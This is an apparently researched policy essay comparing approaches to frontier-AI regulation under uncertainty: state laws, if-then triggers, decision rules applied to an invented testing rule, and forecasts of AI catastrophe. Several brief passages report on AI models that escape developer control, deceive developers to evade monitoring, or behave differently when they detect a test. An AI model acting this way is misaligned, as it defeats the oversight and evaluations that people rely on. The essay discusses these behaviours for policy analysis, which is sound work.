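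Bommasani's group has since disclosed such ties and explained its position more fully. It wants policy both to draw on science and to speed it up. It points out that fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health officials usually want randomised trials or observational data, while economic officials also accept theory and forecasts. Medicine has formal systems for grading how credible a finding is, but AI policy has hardly begun to develop them. To produce more evidence, the group wants governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harms afterwards and protect outside researchers from legal threats. It also recommends strengthening defences that don't depend on AI, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

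The two groups therefore agree on most of what governments should do now, but they disagree more about marginal risk. Bommasani's group wants research to focus on it, while Casper and colleagues note that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative. A government that insisted on knowing the marginal risk before acting might never act.

They also differ on how to decide which developers a rule covers. Bommasani's group warns against relying entirely on thresholds for the money or computing power spent on training a model, since neither is a good measure of danger. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds, at least for process rules, because covering a harmless model does little damage.

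The most important difference may be that Bommasani's group discusses incentives for developers to test their models before release, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require risk assessments. Requirements seem better at producing evidence, because developers that expect bad results have the most reason to decline a voluntary test.

### Evidence other than observed harm

Bommasani was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report counts as evidence not only harm that has already happened but also computer models, simulations, comparisons with past technologies and adversarial tests, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great damage. But physicists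 can make that prediction because they have a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, and nobody has a comparable theory of what advanced AI systems will do.

*The California Report* compares AI to the early internet, which engineers designed for a small community of trusted users. Computer scientists were already pressing for better security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant only to count the machines on the network, but it spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Even then, the weaknesses remained, and they grew much harder to fix as the internet became a commercial network. The report concludes that governments should consider safety while a technology's basic design is still easy to change.

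The other comparisons, with tobacco, fossil fuels, pesticides, building codes and seat belts, all involve dangers that were real. A regulator can learn from them what happens when governments ignore a sound warning. To learn how often warnings are sound, she would also need cases that may have been false alarms, such as genetically modified crops.

The report has firmer data to support its case for disclosure. A 2024 index scored 14 major developers on how much they publish. They averaged 34% for information about training data, 31% for how they reduce risks and 15% for their models' effects on society. The last figure matters as much for judging benefits as for judging harms, because outsiders can't check whether a model makes workers more productive or patients healthier if they can't see who uses it and for what.

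Disclosure can reveal only what a developer knows and chooses to report accurately, so the report also recommends checks by third parties. Thousands of outside researchers are willing to test models, and those without commercial ties to a developer have less reason to please it. But many developers' terms of service forbid safety research or allow the developer to ban people who do it. The report suggests a "safe harbor", a legal protection for good-faith testing like the one computer security researchers have. It also suggests considering protection for whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law, since a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be doing anything illegal.

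### How a trigger works

Evidence makes the public safer only if somebody acts on it. A trigger is a threshold fixed in advance, usually a dangerous capability, paired with a test for that capability and a stricter duty that takes effect if a model reaches the threshold. Bommasani's group notes that such if-then rules are common in fiscal policy and disaster planning. They can appeal to people who disagree about the future, because someone who is sure that AI will never help novices make weapons should expect a trigger for that ability to require nothing beyond testing.

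Some developers have set their own triggers for stricter safeguards. *The California Report* describes Anthropic's plan to apply them to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic added those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic itself had set the threshold, assessed the model and chosen the safeguards.

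Suppose a legislature wrote the trigger instead. Developers must add extra security if a model raises novices' success rate by at least 20 percentage points on a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a pathogen. A tester gives the model to 50 novices and only an internet connection to another 50. In the first group 15 succeed, and in the second 10 do, so the success rates are 30% and 20%. The observed difference is 10 points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval is roughly

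10 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.3 × 0.7/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) = 10 ± 17 points.

The true effect could plausibly be anything from a slight hindrance to an improvement of 27 points, so the test neither establishes the danger nor rules it out. Whether the developer must add the security therefore depends on who carries the burden of proof. The developer is exempt if the duty applies only when a test shows an effect of at least 20 points, but not if it applies unless a test shows a smaller effect.

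The second version gives developers a reason to produce better evidence. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin of error shrinks to about 5 points. The trial would rule out a 20-point effect, and the developer would be free of the duty. Under the first version, the developer would do better to run a small trial that could hardly prove anything. But the second version can be harsh when no good test exists, because a developer might never manage to clear a harmless model. A legislature could reduce this problem by imposing a modest duty, such as better security, when results are inconclusive and banning release only when a danger has been demonstrated.

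Whoever sets the threshold can also undermine the rule. Developers understand their models best, but they can set the threshold too high or raise it when a model gets close. Legislators have less reason to do this, but they may choose a measure that is soon out of date. A developer that tests its own model may pick an easy test, and an evaluator it pays may hesitate to report bad results. Even an honest tester may get misleading results if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

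A lower threshold that gives early warning can reduce the delay between a finding and a response. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google thought that revised versions might reach the critical level within a few months. At that level, a model cuts the resources needed for a serious attack by a factor of ten or more. A regulator could use such a warning to prepare defences before restricting anything.

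Triggers can also loosen rules. A regulator could remove the extra security once a large trial ruled out the danger, or let hospitals use a diagnostic model more widely once a trial showed that it saved lives.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply parts of this approach. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed this level today. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties.

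California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
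- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Information from a model doesn't count if people can easily find something similar elsewhere, so the definition includes a simple test of marginal risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definitions as closely tracking those of California and New York.

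New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315, the first of these laws to require annual independent audits. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and New York removed an audit requirement from its bill, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains.

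| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Closely similar to California's | Closely similar to California's |
| Disclosure | Published safety framework, risk summaries for each new model | Similar, plus a statement to the state every two years | Similar to California's |
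| Independent audit | None; developers say how they use third parties | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect in stages from January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |

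Lawyers disagree about some of the Illinois dates. Wilson Sonsini expects most provisions to apply from January 2027, while The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists incident reporting among the duties that begin in 2028. The FRONTIER Act could override much of all three laws if Congress passes it.

The laws do more to produce evidence than to tighten when it arrives. In California, a large developer must publish the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it applies, and it must follow its own framework. But the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and may change them if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change which models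 and developers the law covers, but only the legislature can make those changes. New York goes a little further, because a new office in its financial regulator can adopt additional reporting requirements without a new law.

The Illinois audits will make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls them compliance audits, and an auditor who checks only compliance could approve a developer that follows a weak framework.

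California's reporting rules also leave out some of the most useful evidence. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. They must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Aviation regulators, by contrast, collect confidential reports of safety incidents, including near misses, and near misses may be the only direct warning of a catastrophe that can happen only once.

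### Does disclosure change anything?

Some scholars worry about "transparency washing", in which governments pursue disclosure but achieve no substantial change. *The California Report* agrees that disclosure alone doesn't prevent or repair harm, but says that journalists, researchers and courts can use published information to put pressure on developers, and that governments should plan how to use it. Casper and colleagues likewise expect developers to take more care once outsiders can inspect their decisions.

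The reply is weaker when outsiders can't see the information. Developers in California may redact their documents to protect trade secrets and security, and the state keeps incident reports confidential. The public will receive only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a vulnerability could help an attacker. But if the public can't judge what a report means and the state has no duty to respond to it, no one might act on an alarming finding.

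Opponents make nearly the reverse complaint, that reporting duties burden companies for the sake of hypothetical harms. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors in Illinois would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Daniel Didech, a sponsor of the bill, replied that the harms aren't theoretical, citing a mass shooting inspired by AI and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. Neither example, as he described it, clearly meets the law's definition of a catastrophe, which requires much more than a criminal using or being influenced by a model. The examples show that AI can contribute to serious harm, but a better defence of the law is that a duty to investigate needs less evidence than a ban would.

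The burden also seems modest for the companies that bear most of it. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and Anthropic supported it, and both already publish safety frameworks. But this also supports the objection that disclosure changes little, because a law that requires what companies already do will produce less new evidence. It would mainly affect developers that publish less and the accuracy of what the others publish, since all three states forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

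Companies may also fear that regulators will use their disclosures to justify stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues answer that if this happens, it will be because the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information about the products it uses. This is a good defence of the public's right to know, but companies would still have an incentive to avoid looking for bad news. A developer would have more reason to look hard if good results could also earn it lighter duties, which none of the three laws clearly promises.

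## One proposed rule judged by each method

The five positions can lead to different decisions about the same rule, even when everyone accepts the same figures. The rule used here to compare them is invented, and so are its numbers. A government proposes independent testing before developers may release their most capable models:

- Testing costs $2 billion a year.
- It may delay benefits, such as new medicines, worth between $0 and $60 billion a year.
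- The catastrophe it is meant to prevent would kill a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million a life.
- Experts put the yearly probability of that catastrophe anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.
- Testing cuts the probability by a tenth, whatever it is.

In a real case people would dispute the last figure as well.

### Expected value and break-even

The expected benefit of testing each year is

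probability × 0.1 × $10 trillion,

which is $10 million at the lowest probability and $10 billion at the highest. Subtracting the cost of testing and the delayed benefits gives the rule's net value per year.

| Yearly probability without the rule | No benefits delayed | $8 billion delayed | $60 billion delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | −$1.99 billion | −$9.99 billion | −$61.99 billion |
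| 1 in 1,000 | −$1 billion | −$9 billion | −$61 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $8 billion | $0 | −$52 billion |

The regulator needs one probability to get a single answer, and there is no neutral way to choose it. Under the principle of insufficient reason, people treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favour any of them. If she treats every probability in the range as equally likely, the average is 0.5% and testing brings $5 billion, so the rule is worth having if it delays nothing. If she treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, the average is about 0.14% and testing brings only $1.4 billion, less than it costs. Sunstein seems right to call the principle "essentially arbitrary".

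Break-even analysis doesn't require her to choose. The rule is worthwhile above a yearly probability of 0.2% if it delays no benefits, 1% if it delays $8 billion in benefits, and 6.2% if it delays $60 billion. The last threshold is six times the highest estimate, so with a delay that costly the rule would not be worthwhile at any probability in the disputed range. Below 0.2%, it would not be worthwhile even with no delay. Break-even analysis narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it, because the disputed range includes probabilities above and below 0.2%.

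People who want regulators to count delayed benefits would ask how long the tests take. At the earlier figure of $155 billion for each year that AI is delayed throughout the US economy, a delay of 19 days costs $8 billion, and one of about four and a half months costs $60 billion. Even at the highest probability, testing would have to take less than three weeks to be worthwhile. It could take longer if people can get most of the benefits from models already on the market.

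### Maximin

Sunstein (2024) argues that agencies should use some version of maximin only in rare cases, when they know too little even for break-even analysis. Under maximin, an agency would reject the rule. Without testing, the worst outcome is a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. With testing, the catastrophe could still happen, and the cost of the tests and the benefits lost to delay would raise the total to as much as $10.062 trillion. The agency would reject the rule even if testing removed 99% of the risk and cost a dollar, because the worst outcome would still be a dollar worse.

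Maximin can favour a measure only if it removes the catastrophe altogether. Suppose a ban on advanced AI would certainly prevent the catastrophe but would sacrifice $1 trillion of benefits a year. Maximin favours the ban because its worst outcome is a loss of $1 trillion, even though the expected loss from the catastrophe is at most $100 billion a year. It would favour any such ban that cost less than $10 trillion, about a third of US output. A regulator who adopts maximin out of caution would therefore accept a ruinously expensive ban while refusing a modest safeguard that only reduces the risk.

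### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is also based on worst cases, but it measures each option by its regret, the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. Manski (2025) defends the method in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, arguing that a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever turns out to be true.

| What happens | Largest regret from adopting the rule | Largest regret from rejecting it |
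|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe, with or without testing | $62 billion | $0 |
| A catastrophe that testing fails to prevent | $62 billion | $0 |
| A catastrophe that testing would prevent | $0 | $9,998 billion |

Minimax regret favours the rule because adopting it can turn out at most $62 billion worse than rejecting it, while rejecting it can turn out almost $10 trillion worse.

The two methods disagree because of the middle row. If a catastrophe is coming whatever the regulator does, both options end terribly, and maximin bases the whole decision on the small difference between them. Minimax regret leaves out the $10 trillion that the regulator couldn't have saved. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, count this as an advantage, because it makes little sense to give up large improvements elsewhere for a tiny one in a single disaster. They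 also compared the methods on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs between 0 and 1. Minimax regret had a slightly lower average cost, 0.329 compared with 0.343 for maximin.

This result gives the rule only limited support because the table contains no probabilities. The rule would still win if the yearly chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion, or if testing prevented one catastrophe in a million instead of one in ten. The regulator has to decide which scenarios are realistic enough to include, and the rule loses if she leaves out the bottom row.

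The verdict can also change when somebody proposes an option that nobody would choose. Suppose a developer suggests a crash programme that would gain $10 trillion if no catastrophe occurs and lose $30 trillion if one does. Its largest regret is about $30 trillion, so it won't be chosen. But if no catastrophe occurs, the regulator will now regret missing the programme's gain, which raises the largest regret to $10 trillion for doing nothing and $10.062 trillion for requiring testing. The method therefore rejects the testing rule. Anderson and Zachary warn that interested parties could exploit this weakness. They also prove that a regret-based method can generally avoid it only by becoming equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities, which the regulator was hoping to do without.

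Britain's electricity system operator uses minimax regret, which it calls "least-worst regret", to advise the government on how much generating capacity to buy. It prices a shortage at the estimated cost to consumers of lost power, and a surplus at the cost of new plant. It recommended 5.0 gigawatts for 2027/28, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026). Even with a price on both errors, officials adjusted the formula's answer to suit their attitude to risk. The 5.0 gigawatts included an extra 0.4 to match the caution that ministers had shown in earlier years.

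The same operator commissioned a review of the method's use in planning the transmission network. Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, object that the method can't account for some scenarios being more likely than others and that its results depend on exactly which scenarios the planners pick. They recommend robust Bayesian analysis, in which planners give each scenario a probability, then vary the probabilities to see whether a choice remains the best or close to the best.

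An AI regulator can combine the two ideas by calculating regret across the disputed range of probabilities instead of across outcomes. If she adopts the rule, her regret is largest, at nearly $62 billion, when the probability is 1 in 100,000 and the delay costs $60 billion. If she rejects it, her regret is largest, at $8 billion, when the probability is 1 in 100 and the rule would have delayed nothing. Minimax regret now favours rejecting the rule, unless she can show that the delay costs less than about $6 billion. Where a range is defensible, this seems the better way to use the method, because the answer depends on how much of the risk testing removes.

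She could also test only some models. Manski shows that when a planner can divide similar cases between two treatments and doesn't know which is better, minimax regret calls for using both. The share that gets the rule is

largest regret from rejecting it ÷ (largest regret from rejecting it + largest regret from adopting it).

With regrets of $8 billion and $62 billion, she would test about 11% of releases, chosen at random, and her largest regret would fall to about $7 billion. By comparing tested with untested models, she could also learn how long testing delays a release, and she could change the share as results came in. She would learn almost nothing about catastrophes, which are too rare for this comparison to detect. Developers whose models she picked might complain of unequal treatment, though each would have had the same chance of being picked. The larger practical problem is that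 so few developers release models of this kind that 11% might mean one model a year or none.

### Demonstrated evidence first

A regulator who insists on demonstrated evidence would exclude the disputed probability of catastrophe and, to be consistent, the disputed delay. She would then compare the rule's cost of $2 billion a year with how much testing reduces harms already on record, and the rule would fail unless it prevented $2 billion of those harms a year. That is a lot to expect of one rule, since it is almost a tenth of the FBI's 2025 total for cyber-enabled crime, including crime that didn't involve AI. A simpler rule that cost $200 million a year would have to prevent only about 1% of that total.

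The result depends on treating both projections alike. If she left out the probability but kept a delay cost of $60 billion, the rule would appear to lose $62 billion a year instead of $2 billion. If she left out the delay cost but kept a probability of 1 in 100, the rule would appear to gain $8 billion.

### Reporting now, testing later

Supporters of rules that produce evidence would split the proposal. They would require developers to report on their models immediately, but to submit a model for independent testing only once it reached a trigger.

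The value of this plan depends on how often the reports give warning in time. Suppose, to add to the invented figures, that reporting costs $100 million a year and never raises a false alarm. Suppose also that the true yearly probability is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and the regulator considers them equally likely. If testing delays no benefits, testing every model is worth about $3 billion a year:

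0.5 × $10 billion + 0.5 × $0.01 billion − $2 billion.

Under the trigger, she pays for testing only when the reports reveal the higher probability. If they do so in time in a share *q* of the dangerous cases, the plan is worth

0.5 × *q* × ($10 billion − $2 billion) − $0.1 billion.

That is $3.9 billion if the reports never miss, but the plan beats testing every model only if *q* is above about 78%.

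The trigger looks much better when delay is costly. If testing holds up $5 billion of benefits a year, testing every model loses about $2 billion, but the trigger is still worth having as long as the reports reveal at least 7% of the dangers in time. Once the delay costs more than $8 billion, testing isn't worthwhile even for the dangerous models, so the trigger is useless. A two-year version of the example, discussed later, accounts for the damage that could happen while the regulator waits.

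Most of the verdicts depend on the probability of catastrophe, the value of the delayed benefits, or whether the regulator can learn anything in time.

| Method | Verdict on the testing rule | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Adopt or reject, depending on the estimates she enters | The probability and the delayed benefits |
| Break-even | Adopt above 0.2% a year with no delay, 1% with $8 billion delayed, 6.2% with $60 billion delayed | Whether the probability is above the threshold that the delay sets |
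| Counting delayed benefits | Reject if the delay costs more than $8 billion | The delayed benefits |
| Maximin | Reject; favour a ban that removes the catastrophe | Whether a catastrophe remains possible, however unlikely |
| Minimax regret across outcomes | Adopt | Which scenarios and options she lists |
| Minimax regret across the disputed probabilities | Reject, unless the delay costs less than about $6 billion | The highest probability and the largest delay she accepts as plausible |
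| Demonstrated evidence first | Reject, unless testing prevents $2 billion a year of recorded harm | Recorded harm, with both projections struck out |
| Trigger | Require reporting now and testing once a model reaches the threshold | Whether the reports reveal the danger in time |

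## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated well enough to use?

In the invented example, testing was worth its cost only if the yearly chance of catastrophe was above 0.2%, or above a higher threshold if testing delayed any benefits. A real regulator would need to know whether the chance was above such a threshold. Most available estimates come from asking people, and their answers differ by far more than a factor of ten.

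### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, but in 2024 they described the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as the most elaborate and best-run attempt to produce them. The Forecasting Research Institute held it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate, in which the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Because nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, they also paid participants for correctly predicting one another's answers.

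The organisers counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Participants gave these chances that AI would cause extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
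| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, but the disagreement within each group is much larger. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the tournament's extinction forecasts into yearly risks and leaves out forecasts of zero. In each of four categories, the forecast at the 95th percentile was at least 66,000 times the one at the 5th. A regulator can also change the result by a factor of 12 to 179 by averaging the forecasts differently.

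Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially moved the other. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views and had little fear that events would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. The format may be another reason so few participants changed their minds. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, several participants recall slow written exchanges, hasty notes and large teams of mostly anonymous strangers.

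The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. If the experts who dropped out were more sceptical than those who stayed, the 3% median is too high, but nobody knows whether they were.

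The Institute later brought together a group sceptical about AI risk and a group concerned about it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports that the sceptics put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. The concerned group was impressed by the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. These differences reflect how people reason about almost anything, so more facts about AI might not remove them.

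The 5% figure in the Institute's newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, neither confirms nor contradicts the tournament's results, because it isn't an estimate of extinction risk and applies only if AI progress is rapid.

Answers can also depend on the wording of the question. In the Institute's survey of the public, people who gave odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected wording to matter less to experts, who already had considered views, and to superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a thousandth of the effect would be larger than the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

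### No past cases and no theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by counting similar past events, deducing it from a theory, or pointing to a record of accurate forecasts. They think all three methods fail for extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from past accidents in a reference class, such as other drivers in the same city. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents a different choice might change the answer by only 20%. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting and helped to run the tournament, thinks the method can work even for events that look unique. A Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015, but a forecaster could still treat it as one of many failed negotiations or withdrawals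 from treaties. For an AI catastrophe, people have proposed reference classes such as extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

Their objection is strongest against a single precise figure. The proposed reference classes do show that a more capable species can destroy a less capable one without meaning to, and that most new technologies don't kill everyone. Those facts may help a regulator, but she can't use them to determine whether the risk is 3% or 0.03%.

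A good theory can substitute for past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests then indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, several researchers have estimated how much computation human-level intelligence requires by assuming that a machine would need about as much as a brain. That assumption is much less well supported than the ones about asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people could control the machine.

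A reader's comment on the essay raises a difficulty that may matter more to a regulator than the others. The chance of an asteroid disaster is low partly because we would try to deflect the asteroid, so it would be absurd to cite that low chance as a reason not to try. Similarly, an expert who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 3% has presumably assumed something about how carefully companies and governments will behave. If she expects strict regulation, her estimate can't show that strict regulation is unnecessary. A regulator needs estimates of the risk both with and without a rule, but surveys usually collect only one estimate.

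### Catching a forecaster who exaggerates small risks

A forecaster who can't explain a probability estimate might still earn trust by forecasting other events accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events.

Suppose two forecasters each answer many questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million.

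Two common scoring rules could expose him. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with true probability *p* below 1%, his floor worsens his expected score by (0.01 − *p*)². Averaged over all his questions, most of which the floor doesn't affect, that comes to

0.01³ ÷ 3 ≈ 0.00000033.

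The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The floor worsens his score by about 0.01² ÷ 4 = 0.000025 per question.

These differences are tiny compared with luck. A single score has a variance of about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores typically strays from its expected value by √(0.1/*N*). Merely to shrink that to the size of the penalty takes

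- 0.1 ÷ 0.000025² ≈ 160 million forecasts with the logarithmic score;
- 0.1 ÷ 0.00000033² ≈ 900 billion forecasts with the Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that detecting a habit of exaggerating rare risks would take around a hundred million forecasts under one rule and a trillion under the other. They conclude that such a habit is "simply empirically undetectable".

That goes too far. The numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so each has separate luck. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them and most of the luck would cancel, so about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Counting how many of the events happen requires far fewer. Suppose a forecaster says 1% about 300 unrelated events that each have a true chance of one in a million. If 1% were right, about three of the events should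 happen, and the chance that none would is 0.99^300, or 5%. A few hundred forecasts would therefore probably be enough to show that hers are too high.

Testing a forecaster's accuracy on rare events takes a few hundred resolved forecasts about comparable events, and none exist for AI extinction. Someone who is accurate about rare earthquakes and bankruptcies might still exaggerate the risk of AI extinction. The forecasts are weak mainly because there are no comparable cases, and the arithmetic of scoring is a smaller problem than the essay suggests.

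Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score pushes estimates upwards, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Suppose a forecaster considers 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% equally plausible. She expects the best score if she reports the average, 3.4%, even though her middle guess is 0.1%. The 3.4% therefore shouldn't be read as the probability she finds most believable, but this is no reason to call it inflated, because an expected-value calculation requires the average.

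### What forecasters reply

Forecasters accept much of this criticism. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit the subject badly because feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. They still think asking for numbers is better than doing without them.

Numerical estimates can reveal disagreements that words hide. Lina Khan, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI disaster at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. Estimates can also show where a disagreement lies. In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 nearer-term indicators, so they disagreed mostly about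 what happens later.

Another reason is that numerical forecasts make people accountable. A commentator who says that AI "could well" end in disaster can never be wrong, whereas the tournament's participants are on record with forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050. One of the 2030 forecasts is about whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

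Forecasters can also argue, as Phillips-Robins does, that an official who refuses to state a probability still acts on one. But this shows only that the official needs a view on whether the probability is above some threshold, not that she can find out from a survey.

The two camps disagree less than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting as research, and they praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning. They want policymakers to ignore surveys that report only the combined answers of many researchers, because an official can't inspect the evidence behind those answers. But they found that the tournament's reasoning was mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster.

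### The record on nearer questions

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI systems achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
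|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually captured, and they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median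 of participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's, though not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and the risk they assigned to any long-term danger, so a regulator can't settle the argument about extinction by trusting whoever did best.

Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress may also have underestimated its danger, but correcting for this has a limited effect. An estimate for 2100 combines the chance that dangerous AI arrives by then with the chance that it kills everyone if it does, and faster progress should raise the first of these. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving a 50% chance to the arrival of such AI and a 0.76% chance to extinction if it arrived. Even if she became certain that it would arrive, her estimate would only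 double. Errors about speed therefore can't explain why one group estimated 0.1% and another 25%. The groups must mostly disagree about what powerful AI would do, which mathematics tests don't measure.

The four surprises in the table also largely reflect one fact, that language models improved faster than people expected. That faster progress brings forward the dangers and any benefits that depend on it, so it doesn't by itself favour stricter or looser rules.

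### Belief and Plausibility

Some of the disagreement may come from using one number to express both doubt due to randomness and doubt due to ignorance. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes separating the two.

He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You could reasonably give three different answers about the chance of rolling a star:

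- *Belief*, the strength of the evidence for a star, is 1/6, because you know of one side with a star.
- *Plausibility*, what remains after subtracting the evidence against, is 4/6, because only two sides certainly lack one.
- *Probability* is 1/3 if you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is the share of the die you know nothing about. If you saw every side, all three answers would be the same.

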